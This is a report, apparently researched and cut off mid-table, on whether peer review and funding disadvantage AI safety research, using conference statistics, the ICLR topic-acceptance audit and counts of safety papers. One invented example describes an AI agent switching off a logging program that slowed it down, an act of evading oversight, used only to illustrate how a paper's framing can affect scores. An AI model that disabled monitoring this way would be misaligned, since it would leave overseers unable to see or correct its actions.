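# Whether peer review and funding decisions disadvantage AI safety research and contested framings

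## How papers and proposals are judged, and what would count as bias

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work before a conference or journal publishes it or a funder pays for it. AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, goes through the same review as other machine learning research. Some safety researchers say that reviewers and grant panels underrate their work, especially when it refers to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Critics of existential-risk research make a similar complaint about that field's funders. Both complaints are hard to check because the main venues reject most submissions, whatever their topic.

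### One conference submission

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026).

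Under the Main Track Handbook for NeurIPS 2026, authors upload an anonymous manuscript and choose a contribution type, such as "Theory" or "Negative Results", which changes how reviewers should read the criteria. Reviewers then bid by marking the submissions they would like to review, and the organisers use the bids as one input when they match papers to reviewers. Topic can already matter at this stage, because a paper that attracts few bids may well end up with reviewers who work on something else.

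Each reviewer writes comments and gives separate scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. They also give an overall score from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), where 3 or lower is a recommendation to reject and 4 or higher is a recommendation to accept. Reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5.

An area chair, the senior reviewer who reads the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, now writes a first summary to tell the authors what might change the outcome. The authors reply to each review but cannot revise the paper. Authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss it together, after which the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. Among other conferences, ICML limits the exchange to three rounds of 5,000 characters each, and ICLR lets authors revise the manuscript during the discussion. After these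 discussions, the area chair writes a recommendation and discusses it with a senior area chair, whose job is to keep decisions consistent across area chairs.

An area chair can overrule even a unanimous set of reviewers, given a justification as thorough as a full review, and the organisers write in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* that area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program". *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that area chairs accepted 32.7% of the papers with a mean score between 5 and 6. Of these papers, they accepted 35.4% when the reviewers' comments were mostly positive in tone and 18.8% when they were mostly negative. This is a correlation, and a negative tone may simply reflect a flaw that the score understated. Still, a topic could lose out both when reviewers score a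 paper and when an area chair decides between papers with the same scores.

An acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR reports that it accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, or 27.4% of all valid submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers removed another 779 for breaking rules, so the rate among the 13,763 papers that got a decision was about 39%. If authors in one field withdraw more readily after bad first reviews, that field will compare better with others on the second measure than on the first. ICLR's 2026 process was also unusual because, after someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers, the organisers reset all scores to their values before the author replies and brought in new area chairs. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives NeurIPS's acceptance rate as 24.52% of valid submissions, the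 same measure as ICLR's 27.4%.

### Journals and grant panels

At a journal, an editor reads the manuscript first and may reject it without outside review (desk rejection). The editor can do this because the subject seems wrong for the readership, so one person's view of a topic can end the process and leave no scores to analyse. If the editor is interested, two or three referees report, and the authors may revise over several rounds and many months. Conferences also desk-reject, but mostly for procedural faults. In 2026, for example, ICLR desk-rejected papers that cited works that do not exist.

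A grant panel judges a plan, since there are no results yet. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two main arrangements. In one, outside reviewers report independently and a panel then discusses their reports. In the other, a standing panel with dedicated members does the entire review. In both, reviewers use criteria the funder has set in advance. Many funders then rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The cutoff depends on the budget, so a proposal just below it may be as good as the one just above.

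The research that Schweiger and colleagues review gives some reason to distrust fine distinctions near that line. Studies found low, very low or no agreement between reviewers of the same proposal. Panels may be able to tell good proposals from flawed ones but struggle to rank the best. Some studies also found that reviewers favour applicants from their own field. One study of the European Research Council found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research, meaning research likely to fail rather than dangerous research. This bias appeared mostly at the stage where panel members had only a short description and a CV. A speculative safety proposal from a small field could suffer from both tendencies even if no one on the panel objected to safety research.

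### Two forms of the complaint

The broad version of the complaint is that reviewers consider safety as a topic less scientific or less useful than work that makes systems more capable, so they score a safety paper below an equally good paper on faster training.

The narrower form of bias is against contested framings, which are ways of posing a research problem whose premises many qualified reviewers reject. For example, a paper on making a chatbot harder to trick into giving dangerous instructions may be judged fairly, while a paper that poses its problem as humans losing control of AI is not. The average result for safety papers at a conference would hide this bias if safety papers did well as a group but those with one framing did badly.

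Which framing is contested depends on who is reviewing. People who fund work on existential risk generally accept the premise that AI might cause extinction, so to them a paper that disputes it has the contested framing. Critics of the premise are therefore making the narrower complaint with the roles reversed.

NeurIPS asks its area chairs to counter biases they notice in reviews, and adds that "Unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". This comes close to conceding the broad complaint, but NeurIPS doesn't name the subjects or give figures, so the statement does little more than make the complaint plausible.

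### Disparity, score penalty and topic bias

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between topics, whatever its cause. Some disparities have causes other than bias. When NeurIPS (2026) chose the workshops for its three host cities, it accepted 21.5% of the proposals for Sydney, 25.4% for Paris and 23.6% for Atlanta. The organisers attributed the variation to the number of proposals and the number of rooms.

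A score penalty is how much reviewers mark a paper down because of its topic or framing, with its merit held fixed. Suppose a team tests an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer, and finds that in 12 of 100 runs the agent switches off a logging program that was slowing it down. The team writes two introductions for its paper. The reliability version presents the behaviour as a fault that would cause a company to lose its records. The extinction version adds that the fault matters as a small, early example of AI systems slipping out of human control, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. The experiments, tables and code are identical in both versions.

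Suppose three reviewers would give the reliability version scores of 5, 4 and 4, and the same three would give the extinction version 4, 4 and 3 if they had not seen the other version. The means are 4.33 and 3.67, so the score penalty is 0.67. A claim of bias compares these two means, but ordinary reviewing produces only one of them because the team submits only one version.

The same gap in knowledge affects whole groups of papers. Let A be the mean score that papers with the contested framing received, B the mean they would have received in an uncontested framing, and C the mean of all other papers. Then

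C − A = (B − A) + (C − B).

The disparity in scores, C − A, is the sum of the average score penalty, B − A, and everything else, C − B. If C is 4.0 and A is 3.6, the disparity is 0.4, but the penalty could be 0.3 (if B is 3.9) or zero (if B is 3.6). There can also be a penalty without a disparity. If A and C are both 4.0, B might still be 4.3, in which case the papers are strong enough to offset a penalty that no table of outcomes would reveal. Conference data supply A and C but never B. The problem is worse for the broad complaint, because a paper on controlling AI agents can't be rewritten as a paper on image compression. The best anyone can do is compare papers that seem alike in other respects.

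Topic bias is a difference in judgement caused by a work's topic or framing rather than its merit under the venue's stated criteria. It can affect the decisions of area chairs, editors and grant panels as well as reviewers' scores. The stated criteria matter because they usually include significance. The chairs of ICLR, explaining their policies for 2027, call a paper's correctness "mostly objective" but its significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's collective taste. A reviewer who finds talk of extinction fanciful could therefore give a paper a low mark for significance and claim to be following the stated criteria.

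Sometimes that claim would hold up. ICLR tells its reviewers to stay open-minded about a paper's potential value to the whole community even if it does not interest them, so a reviewer can justify a low mark with a considered view that the result would matter to few people, but not with their own lack of interest. The invented paper is a clearer case because both versions give the lost records as the ordinary reason to care about the result. Mentioning a further reason that the reviewer rejects does not make the lost records less important. If the paper rested its whole significance on extinction, a reviewer who rejects that premise would have a much better case.

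### Other explanations of a disparity

Suppose safety papers, or safety papers with one framing, do turn out to fare worse. At least six explanations compete with topic bias.

- The submissions may be weaker on average. About 20% of submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee, and those that reached full review succeeded at about half the rate of the others. A topic that attracts many newcomers would show a low acceptance rate even if reviewers never noticed the topic.
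- The work may not fit the venue. A philosophical argument about control sent to a conference that mainly wants theorems and experiments is likely to fail there, and might do well in a philosophy journal.
- The reviewers may lack the expertise. This does not always hurt the authors, since a reviewer from another field can miss errors as well as merits. Self-reported confidence is a poor guide to it: NeurIPS warns area chairs that the confidence score may be "more a measure of personality", and Jung and colleagues found almost no difference in mean confidence between accepted and rejected borderline papers (3.58 against 3.61).
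- Reviewers in different fields may use the scale differently, so that a 4 in one expresses the same opinion as a 5 in another. NeurIPS now tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area. That should help consistency within a subject, but it leaves differences between subjects for more senior people to catch.
- Money or space may be short. A funder with a small budget for one programme will refuse good proposals there while funding weaker ones in a richer programme.
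- Authors select themselves. Those who expect hostility may tone the framing down, go to a friendlier venue or never write the paper. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the papers anyone can observe are not a random sample of the work done. It can hide a penalty as easily as mimic one, for instance if only the strongest teams dare to submit the contested version.

Some of these are still unfair to authors, such as when a safety paper goes to three reviewers who do not know the field. The remedy in that case is to recruit better-matched reviewers, which does not require anyone to change their attitude to extinction.

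### When a demand for evidence is fair

Reviewers of speculative papers often ask for evidence, usually because the venue has told them to, though authors may see the request as hostile. NeurIPS instructs reviewers in its general guidelines to check whether claims are "well supported". It also has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, but authors must still support their claims strongly.

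Reviewers also expect papers outside AI safety to show that the problem they address is real. ICLR's reviewer guide includes an example of a good negative review, written about an ordinary paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). One of the review's main objections is that the paper never shows that its problem "is a real thing". The same comment on a paper about loss of control is therefore a standard criticism.

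The comparison in the invented case works only because the extinction version claims no more from the experiment than the reliability version does, and offers the larger danger as a reason for interest. If it said that 12 runs in 100 *show* that AI systems will escape human control, the data would not support that claim. The two versions would no longer have equal merit, and reviewers would be right to give the extinction version a lower mark for quality.

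A demand for evidence becomes a double standard when reviewers waive it for comparable claims in other papers. Many papers could open by promising that a method will speed up drug discovery or bring household robots closer, with only a benchmark result as evidence. If reviewers accept those claims as motivation but require a safety paper to prove its own, they are holding the safety paper to a stricter standard. The same is true if they ask for experiments in a safety paper submitted as theory, since NeurIPS says that reviewers should not penalise theory papers for lacking them. A single harsh review can rarely establish a double standard, because doing so requires comparing how the same or similar reviewers treated other papers.

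### Four kinds of evidence

Comparing the success rates of papers or proposals on different topics can establish a disparity but not its cause. Comparing outcomes at equal scores, as in an audit of ICLR decisions from 2021 to 2026, can detect a difference at the area chair's stage but not a penalty already in the scores. Review texts record the reasons reviewers gave, though NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree. Randomised experiments give reviewers versions of one manuscript that differ only in topic, framing or conclusion, so they come closest to supplying the missing number B.

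## Acceptance by topic at equal reviewer scores at ICLR, 2021–2026

ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so outsiders can check how different topics fare. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, a July 2026 preprint by Xu, Dai and colleagues, covers 50,289 submissions from 2021 to 2026. It compares topics first by overall acceptance rate, then by acceptance rate among papers with the same mean score.

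### Acceptance rates by topic

ICLR's 21 official subject labels go back only to 2024, so Xu and colleagues derived topics from the papers themselves. They used a clustering program, BERTopic, to group titles and abstracts by content into 322 candidate topics. They then turned each topic's keywords into a search pattern and assigned a paper to every topic whose pattern matched its title or abstract. A paper on graph networks for medical scans could therefore count towards several topics, and some papers match none. The main comparison covers the 146 topics that each have at least 250 papers, including at least 30 with borderline scores.

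Acceptance rates here count withdrawn papers as submissions if they had received at least three reviews before withdrawal, which brings the yearly rates within a percentage point of ICLR's own. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%. By topic, it ranged from 18.3% for "recognition" to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs.

Some of that range is luck. If topic made no difference, about 7 of the 146 topics would still differ from the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level. In fact 59 did. Xu and colleagues then applied three corrections for making so many comparisons at once:

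- Benjamini–Hochberg, which holds the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%, leaves 49.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli, which gives the same guarantee however the topics overlap, leaves 31.
- Holm, which holds the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, leaves 19.

Since many papers belong to several topics, 31 is a safer count than 49. Under all three corrections, medical imaging and graph contrastive learning stay below the overall rate and robot manipulation stays above it. The differences between topics at ICLR are therefore real, though weaker submissions or any of the other ordinary explanations could account for them.

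The preprint reports no separate result for AI safety or for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) in its text or tables, and most of the 146 rates appear only in a chart. The closest category discussed in the text is "Societal/Fairness", an official label that ICLR used only in 2024. It is one of three 2024-only labels with the most extreme disadvantages, but Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may partly explain this. Fairness research is mostly about how systems treat different groups of people, so even a well-defined fairness label would provide weak evidence about papers on losing control of AI.

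### Does topic help predict the decision?

A topic may have a low acceptance rate simply because its papers get low scores. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues compared two models of the decision. The first predicts a paper's probability of acceptance, P, from its mean score S and its year Y:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βS + γY

The left side is the log-odds of acceptance, which puts the probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit so that a straight line can describe it. The second model adds a term for each topic. A term of zero means that papers on the topic are as likely to be accepted as others with the same score and year. A term of −0.5 would lower a 50% chance of acceptance to about 38%.

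Adding terms to a model always improves its fit a little because the terms absorb noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures this improvement, and it would average about the number of added terms if topic were irrelevant. Xu and colleagues added 277 terms and got a statistic of 341.2 (p = 0.005).

This first version counts a paper once for each topic it matches, so 44,177 papers produce 113,290 observations. Allowing for this duplication raises the p-value to 0.018. The model also treats the effect of year as linear, although scores fell abruptly in 2026.

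A stricter version fixes both problems. It has one row for each of 48,800 papers, tests all 146 topics together and fits a separate curve between score and acceptance for every year. The test statistic is 180.4, compared with about 146 expected if topic made no difference to acceptance at equal scores (p = 0.028).

This modest result is the most trustworthy in the preprint. With almost 49,000 papers, even small effects can be statistically significant. For comparison, the researchers added six facts about each paper's reviews, such as how far the scores diverged and how long the reviews were. These improved the fit by 234.2, compared with 72 expected by chance, so they were far more informative about the decision than topic was. The topic result still held with these facts included (p = 0.019). It also held when the researchers added the separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation,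 available from 2024.

The model doesn't include the authors' institution. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) used much the same design on earlier ICLR papers in *An Open Review of OpenReview*. They found that coming from a top-ten university helped a paper as much as an extra 0.15 points on its mean score. If robotics papers, for example, come disproportionately from famous universities, that fame could explain some of their apparent advantage.

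Xu and colleagues also expressed the differences between topics in score points. They fitted a separate curve for each topic,

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × score,

and found the score at which acceptance reaches 50%. The left side is zero at that point, so the threshold is −β₀/β₁. With β₀ = −15 and β₁ = 3, for example, it would be 5.0. They standardised scores within each year beforehand so that the fall in 2026 would not distort the result.

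Of the 278 topics, chain-of-thought (having a model write out intermediate steps) had the lowest threshold, 4.94, and activation functions, a basic component of neural networks, had the highest, 5.75. Some topics may have had as few as 80 papers, and two ordinary topics would differ by much less than the 0.81 points between these extremes.

### The eightfold ratio

Xu and colleagues also compared topics without fitting curves. They took all papers whose mean score was within 0.125 of a given value, kept the topics with at least 50 such papers, and compared the five topics with the highest acceptance rates to the five with the lowest.

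| Mean score | Topics compared | All papers | Top five topics | Bottom five topics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 76 | 5.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% | undefined |
| 4.5 | 62 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% | 8.0 |
| 5.0 | 55 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% | 8.0 |
| 5.5 | 40 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% | 2.9 |
| 6.0 | 36 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% | 1.8 |

Xu and colleagues describe the eightfold difference in acceptance at equal scores as an observed maximum, not a typical effect, so it doesn't show that topic decides everything near the borderline. There are two reasons to discount the ratio, and the second is more serious.

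First, picking the best and worst five of 55 topics guarantees a gap. If every topic had the same true acceptance rate of 29.6% and about 78 papers in the band, luck alone would put the top five near 39% and the bottom five near 21%, a ratio of a little under 2. The observed ratio is 8, so luck alone does not explain the gap.

Second, the table pools raw scores from six years, and a raw 5.0 was a much better score in 2026 than before. In 2024 the average submission had a mean score of 5.11, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics*, so a 5.0 was slightly below average. In 2026 each of the 20 topics that Xu and colleagues list individually had a median score below 4.7.

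Part of the fall may be an artefact of ICLR's reset after the leak, because the 2026 scores leave out changes reviewers made after reading the authors' replies. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) found in *Paper Copilot* that these changes were larger for stronger papers in 2024 and 2025. Xu and colleagues suggest other reasons for the recent fall in acceptance thresholds, such as a larger pool of reviewers, but do not mention the reset.

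Pooling the years can create a gap in acceptance rates between topics even if ICLR treats them identically. Suppose ICLR accepted 10% of papers with a 5.0 before 2026 and 50% in 2026, whatever the topic. A topic with nine tenths of its 5.0 papers in 2026 would have a pooled acceptance rate of 46%, more than three times the 14% rate for a topic with one tenth of its 5.0 papers in 2026.

The 10% and 50% figures are invented, but topics do differ in their mix of years. The number of papers on test-time scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer before it answers, rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026. The number on graph neural networks, an older subject, rose from 416 to 444.

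### The 2026 figures and chance

Xu and colleagues also give figures for 2026 alone, which avoid the problem of pooling years. Among 47 topics at a score of about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 15.29 points apart. If the rates follow a bell curve, a spread of that size would put the top five topics roughly 20 points above the bottom five, compared with 46 points in the pooled table. Unless topics differed much more in earlier years, pooling probably produced a large part of the 46-point gap.

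Even the 2026 figures include luck. To estimate roughly how much, we can assume that each of the 47 topics had 75 papers in the band and the same true acceptance rate of 30%. The text does not report the number of papers per topic, but the top and bottom groups in the pooled table averaged 84 and 72 at this score.

The standard error of one topic's observed rate is then √(0.3 × 0.7 / 75), or 5.3 points. The difference between two topics has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 7.5 points. Half of these differences will be larger than 0.674 × 7.5, or about 5 points. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the observed rates will be 2.56 × 5.3, or about 14 points, apart.

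If topic had no effect, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 5 points and a spread of about 14. The observed values are 6.2 and 15.3. After subtracting the chance variation, the topics' true acceptance rates have a standard deviation of perhaps 3 or 4 points.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed group sizes. Luck would account for the entire median gap if each topic had 50 papers. With 150, it would produce a median gap of 3.6 points and a spread of 9.6, so topic could explain more of the observed differences. The assumed 30% acceptance rate may also be too low for 2026, when a 5.0 was a good score, and a rate closer to 50% would mean slightly more noise. Publishing the number of papers behind each of the 47 rates would resolve most of this uncertainty.

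The calculation is consistent with the p-value of 0.028 in the stricter model. Acceptance seems to vary by topic among papers with equal scores, but the difference is small for most pairs of topics.

### Why an equal-score gap is hard to interpret

Xu and colleagues stress that their results do not imply "equal latent quality at equal scores". Two papers that both score 5.0 may differ in merit, and the area chair may have noticed the difference.

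Even the direction of a gap in acceptance rates at equal scores can mislead about whether AI safety papers are disadvantaged. Suppose reviewers mark safety papers down by half a point, so that a paper worth 5.5 gets a 5.0. If area chairs notice and compensate, they will accept it as often as other papers with a 5.5. Safety papers will then have a higher acceptance rate than other papers with the same scores, which would look like favouritism. If area chairs don't adjust the scores, there will be no gap, although the penalty will still reduce the number of safety papers accepted. Safety papers would have a lower rate at equal scores only if area chairs added a disadvantage of their own, or if reviewers had been too generous to them and area chairs discounted the scores.

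Reviewers' scores differ a lot by topic. After standardising by year, the mean score was 4.49 for the 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates and 5.11 for the 20 with the highest. The low group also had lower acceptance rates within every score band, by 7 to 21 percentage points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular because they grouped the topics by acceptance rate.

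The researchers tested several explanations for the differences at equal scores, mostly in a simple form.

One possible explanation is that topics with high thresholds have more expert and therefore stricter reviewers. If so, thresholds should rise with reviewers' confidence in their own judgement, but the correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.102, p = 0.626). These figures are inconsistent with the preprint's stated coverage of 278 topics, which would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the same correlation. The printed p-value fits about 25 areas, so the test may be much weaker than it looks. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of their expertise.

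Another possible explanation is that communities use the scale differently. Standardising the scores within each area left 79% of the spread in acceptance, so a simple shift or stretch of the scale can't be the whole explanation. However, standardising also removes any real difference in average quality between areas, so it is hard to know what the remaining 79% represents.

Fast-growing areas might also attract weaker papers. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between an area's growth and the change in its acceptance rate (r = −0.052, p = 0.86). For example, datasets and benchmarks grew by 459%, while the area's acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points. But the data don't directly measure the quality of the new papers.

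Topics with high thresholds needed higher marks for both soundness and contribution. Area chairs might reasonably care more about novelty in young fields and rigour in mature ones, but that should raise the mark needed for one and lower it for the other.

The last test comes closest to measuring the effect of framing. The researchers counted promotional words such as "novel" and "breakthrough" in titles and found no relation to a topic's acceptance rate (r ≈ 0.01, p = 0.94). Because the test covers only promotional language, it doesn't show whether reviewers object to papers that cite the risk of human extinction as motivation.

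Authors' replies to reviewers are another possible explanation, especially in 2026. Jung and colleagues found that among papers with low or borderline scores, those with faster and longer replies were accepted more often. In 2026, the new area chairs read these replies, but the restored scores could not reflect them. Xu and colleagues controlled for the number and length of replies, and the topic result held. They did not measure whether the replies were convincing, which is presumably what matters to an area chair.

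### Emerging topics

New subjects did well. Xu and colleagues define an emerging topic as one with at most five papers in 2023, at least 30 in 2025 and at least 50 in 2026. They compared ten of these with ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly. ICLR accepted on average 40.5% of papers on the emerging topics in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026, compared with 27.5% and 24.6% for the established ones. (The preprint's text puts the 2025 gap at 16.0 points, but its own averages differ by 13.0.)

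In 2025 the emerging topics also had better scores, with a median of 5.46 against 4.97, so their higher acceptance rate is unsurprising. In 2026 the medians were nearly equal (4.29 and 4.22), but the acceptance rate for emerging topics was still 7.9 points higher. This could be because area chairs favour fashionable subjects, because good researchers move to new subjects early, or because authors take up a topic after seeing papers on it succeed, in which case acceptance causes the topic's growth.

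These results are evidence against a general resistance to new subjects at ICLR. They are weaker evidence on whether it disadvantages safety research, since most of the ten emerging topics concern making models more capable, such as mathematical reasoning and test-time scaling. The topic closest to safety is hallucination mitigation, which tries to stop language models from stating falsehoods. In 2026, ICLR accepted 28.7% of the 108 submissions on this topic, compared with 28.5% of all papers.

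A topic's acceptance rate relative to the conference average can also change quickly. Graph and geometry learning went from 4.9 points above the average in 2024 to 5.9 points below it in 2026, so the acceptance rate for safety papers two years ago may be a poor guide to the rate now.

### Matching reviewers to kinds of work at ACL 2023

Some of these differences could arise because papers go to reviewers who have little interest in them. ACL, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tried to reduce this problem in 2023. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), published with the proceedings, describes the attempt.

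They were concerned about reviews they call "meh", in which the reviewer finds no serious fault but still gives a middling score. In an earlier survey they cite, 54% of reviewers said they had been assigned papers in the right area whose subject did not interest them. If reviewers respond to safety papers this way, those papers could receive lower scores without any stated objection that their authors could answer.

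ACL asked authors to name their paper's topic, its language if not English, and its type of contribution. There were 11 types, including engineering experiments, theory, reproductions of earlier studies and position papers. Reviewers stated their preferences in the same terms, and an optimisation program assigned papers to match as many of the three as possible. ACL used similarity to the reviewer's own publications, which conferences often rely on, only as a last resort. About 85% of the 12,606 reviews came from reviewers who had expressed interest in the paper's type of contribution.

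Every unusual type of paper except surveys did at least as well as mainstream ones. Engineering experiments, the most common type, had an acceptance rate of 46.7%, counting both the main conference and a secondary publication called *Findings*. The rate was 66.3% for reproductions, 56.9% for theory, 53.5% for position papers and 51.8% for interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, which many safety researchers consider part of their field.

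There were only about 99 position papers, so chance could explain their lead of 6.8 points over all other papers. The lead for reproductions is harder to explain by chance, even though there were only about 80 of them.

Xu and colleagues cite ACL as a case where an earlier disadvantage for such papers disappeared after deliberate matching. But Rogers and colleagues write that they cannot tell how much of the good results came from matching and how much from growing interest in these kinds of work. They also compare papers only within 2023 and give no earlier rates for the same types.

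Their comparison of matched and unmatched reviewers doesn't settle the matter either. The largest visible difference was that reviewers outside their area gave high confidence ratings about 14% less often. Reviewers matched by type of contribution had 1.18 times the odds of revising their review or joining the discussion after submitting it. A real test would randomly assign some papers to reviewers by the new method and others by the old one.

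ACL also replaced the overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement. With these, a reviewer who finds a safety paper correct but its motivation fanciful could record both opinions. The three reviewers of a paper agreed on whether it was sound in 54% of cases and whether it was exciting in 44%, but after correction for chance agreement, the two scores were about equally unreliable.

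### Publishing acceptance by area

Xu and colleagues want conferences to publish acceptance rates for each area at each score level after every review cycle. ICLR could do so immediately because its reviews are public. The NeurIPS organisers would have to publish the rates themselves. When Xu and colleagues tried to repeat their audit on NeurIPS 2024, they found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones, because authors choose whether to release them.

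They also propose that each research community write down what it expects of a good paper. This would help with the disagreement over speculative safety work, where authors and reviewers may have different standards of evidence. For individual papers, they suggest adjusting for habitually strict or lenient reviewers and asking authors with several submissions to rank them, a practice ICML adopted as policy for 2026. Neither would correct a penalty that most reviewers of a topic share.

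Publishing the rates could lead authors to relabel their papers to fit the areas with the best odds. Xu and colleagues reply to this objection that authors already choose labels strategically and that open incentives are better than hidden ones. Labels are a problem for safety research even without such relabeling. A paper on stopping an agent from disabling its logs could go under safety, reinforcement learning or language models, and authors who expect hostility have a reason to avoid the safety label. A published rate for the safety area would cover only papers submitted under that label.

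## AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

Xu and colleagues give no separate figures for AI safety, so the best data on how the field fares at the main conferences come from a count of accepted papers that researchers put online in 2026. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

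In this scheme, AI safety covers misalignment and risks from the most capable models, but not biased hiring software or chatbots that invent facts. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. The team published its prompts and the model's reasoning for each safety paper, and concedes that the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy.

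### Growth and its limits as evidence

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Safety papers make up a similar share of papers at all three conferences, so this shouldn't distort the trend much.

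Four subfields account for 73% of the 2,328 safety papers across all years: 657 papers are on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone manipulates its input) and 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 34 are on scheming and deception, 9 on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried to), 5 on model organisms (models that researchers give a dangerous trait in order to study it) and 2 on AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally).

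The small size of these subfields doesn't show that reviewers are hostile to contested framings, which are probably most common there. The model assigned each paper to only one subfield, so it could have put a paper on using one AI system to watch another under monitoring, which has 53 papers, instead of control. Researchers may also have submitted very little on these subjects, and a count of accepted papers can't distinguish few submissions from many rejections. The count also doesn't record whether a paper mentions extinction, so it has little bearing on the narrower complaint.

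The totals also depend heavily on how safety is defined. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 503 language-model papers at ICLR 2026 on alignment or preference optimisation (training a model on judgements of which answers are better), and 415 on interpretability or the analysis of models' internal representations. These categories overlap, so the counts can't be added together. If safety's share at ICLR was close to the pooled 8.3%, the classification included only about 445 safety papers there, fewer than PIRA Blog's alignment category alone. That category presumably includes a lot of work on making chatbots more useful.

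Even on the stricter definition, the share of safety papers rose 25-fold, so the conferences are not refusing them outright. Safety papers could still face a penalty, because a field that submits more papers can have more accepted even if each one is less likely to get in. For example, ICLR accepted 5,357 papers in 2026, 45% more than in 2025, even though its overall acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, according to its *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026).

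Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a verified link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the team's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. Outside researchers may be less inclined to motivate their work with extinction. If so, the field could have grown without any improvement for papers motivated by extinction risk.

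Still, papers linked to that community rose from about 0.2% of all accepted papers to at least 1.3%. Reviewers are not keeping these researchers out, though the figures don't show how the researchers framed their accepted papers.

### The relative acceptance rate

To find out whether safety papers have worse odds than others, we need to compare acceptances with submissions. The relative acceptance rate does this by dividing a topic's share of accepted papers by its share of submissions. If a conference accepts *a* of *n* safety papers and *A* of *N* papers overall, then

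R = (a / A) / (n / N) = (a / n) / (A / N).

In the second form, R is the topic's acceptance rate divided by the conference's. If R is 1, safety papers are accepted at the same rate as submissions overall.

Safety papers made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026. Whether they did better or worse than average depends on their share of submissions. Suppose a conference accepts 27.4% of all submissions. If safety made up 7% of submissions, R is 8.3 / 7, or 1.19, and the acceptance rate for safety papers is about 32.5%. If it made up 10%, R is 0.83 and the rate is about 22.7%.

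Rearranging the formula shows why the trend is uninformative:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × R.

If R was 0.8 in both 2019 and 2026, it cancels out of the growth figure, which therefore would not show this constant disadvantage. Safety's accepted share could even have grown while R fell. For example, if safety papers went from 0.3% of submissions with an R of 1 to 12% with an R of 0.69, their share of accepted papers would still have risen from 0.3% to 8.3%.

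The formula makes very large disparities look unlikely. Safety papers would have had to make up 16.6% of submissions in 2026 to have had half the average acceptance rate. That share is hard to believe under such a narrow definition, but nobody seems to have counted the safety submissions.

Even a reliable value of R would measure a disparity and not a penalty.

### Which submissions to count

The share of submissions depends on what counts as a submission. In 2026 ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions but 38.9% of the papers that received a decision. Xu and colleagues, who leave out some of the withdrawn papers, use a third base of 18,790. (ICLR's own figures don't quite add up: the decided, withdrawn and desk-rejected papers come to 59 more than the stated total. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

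If authors in one field withdraw more readily than others, the choice can turn a disadvantage into an advantage. Suppose ICLR received 1,800 safety papers and accepted 444 of them, and 700 left the process without a decision:

| Papers counted | All papers | Acceptance rate | Safety papers (invented) | Acceptance rate | R |
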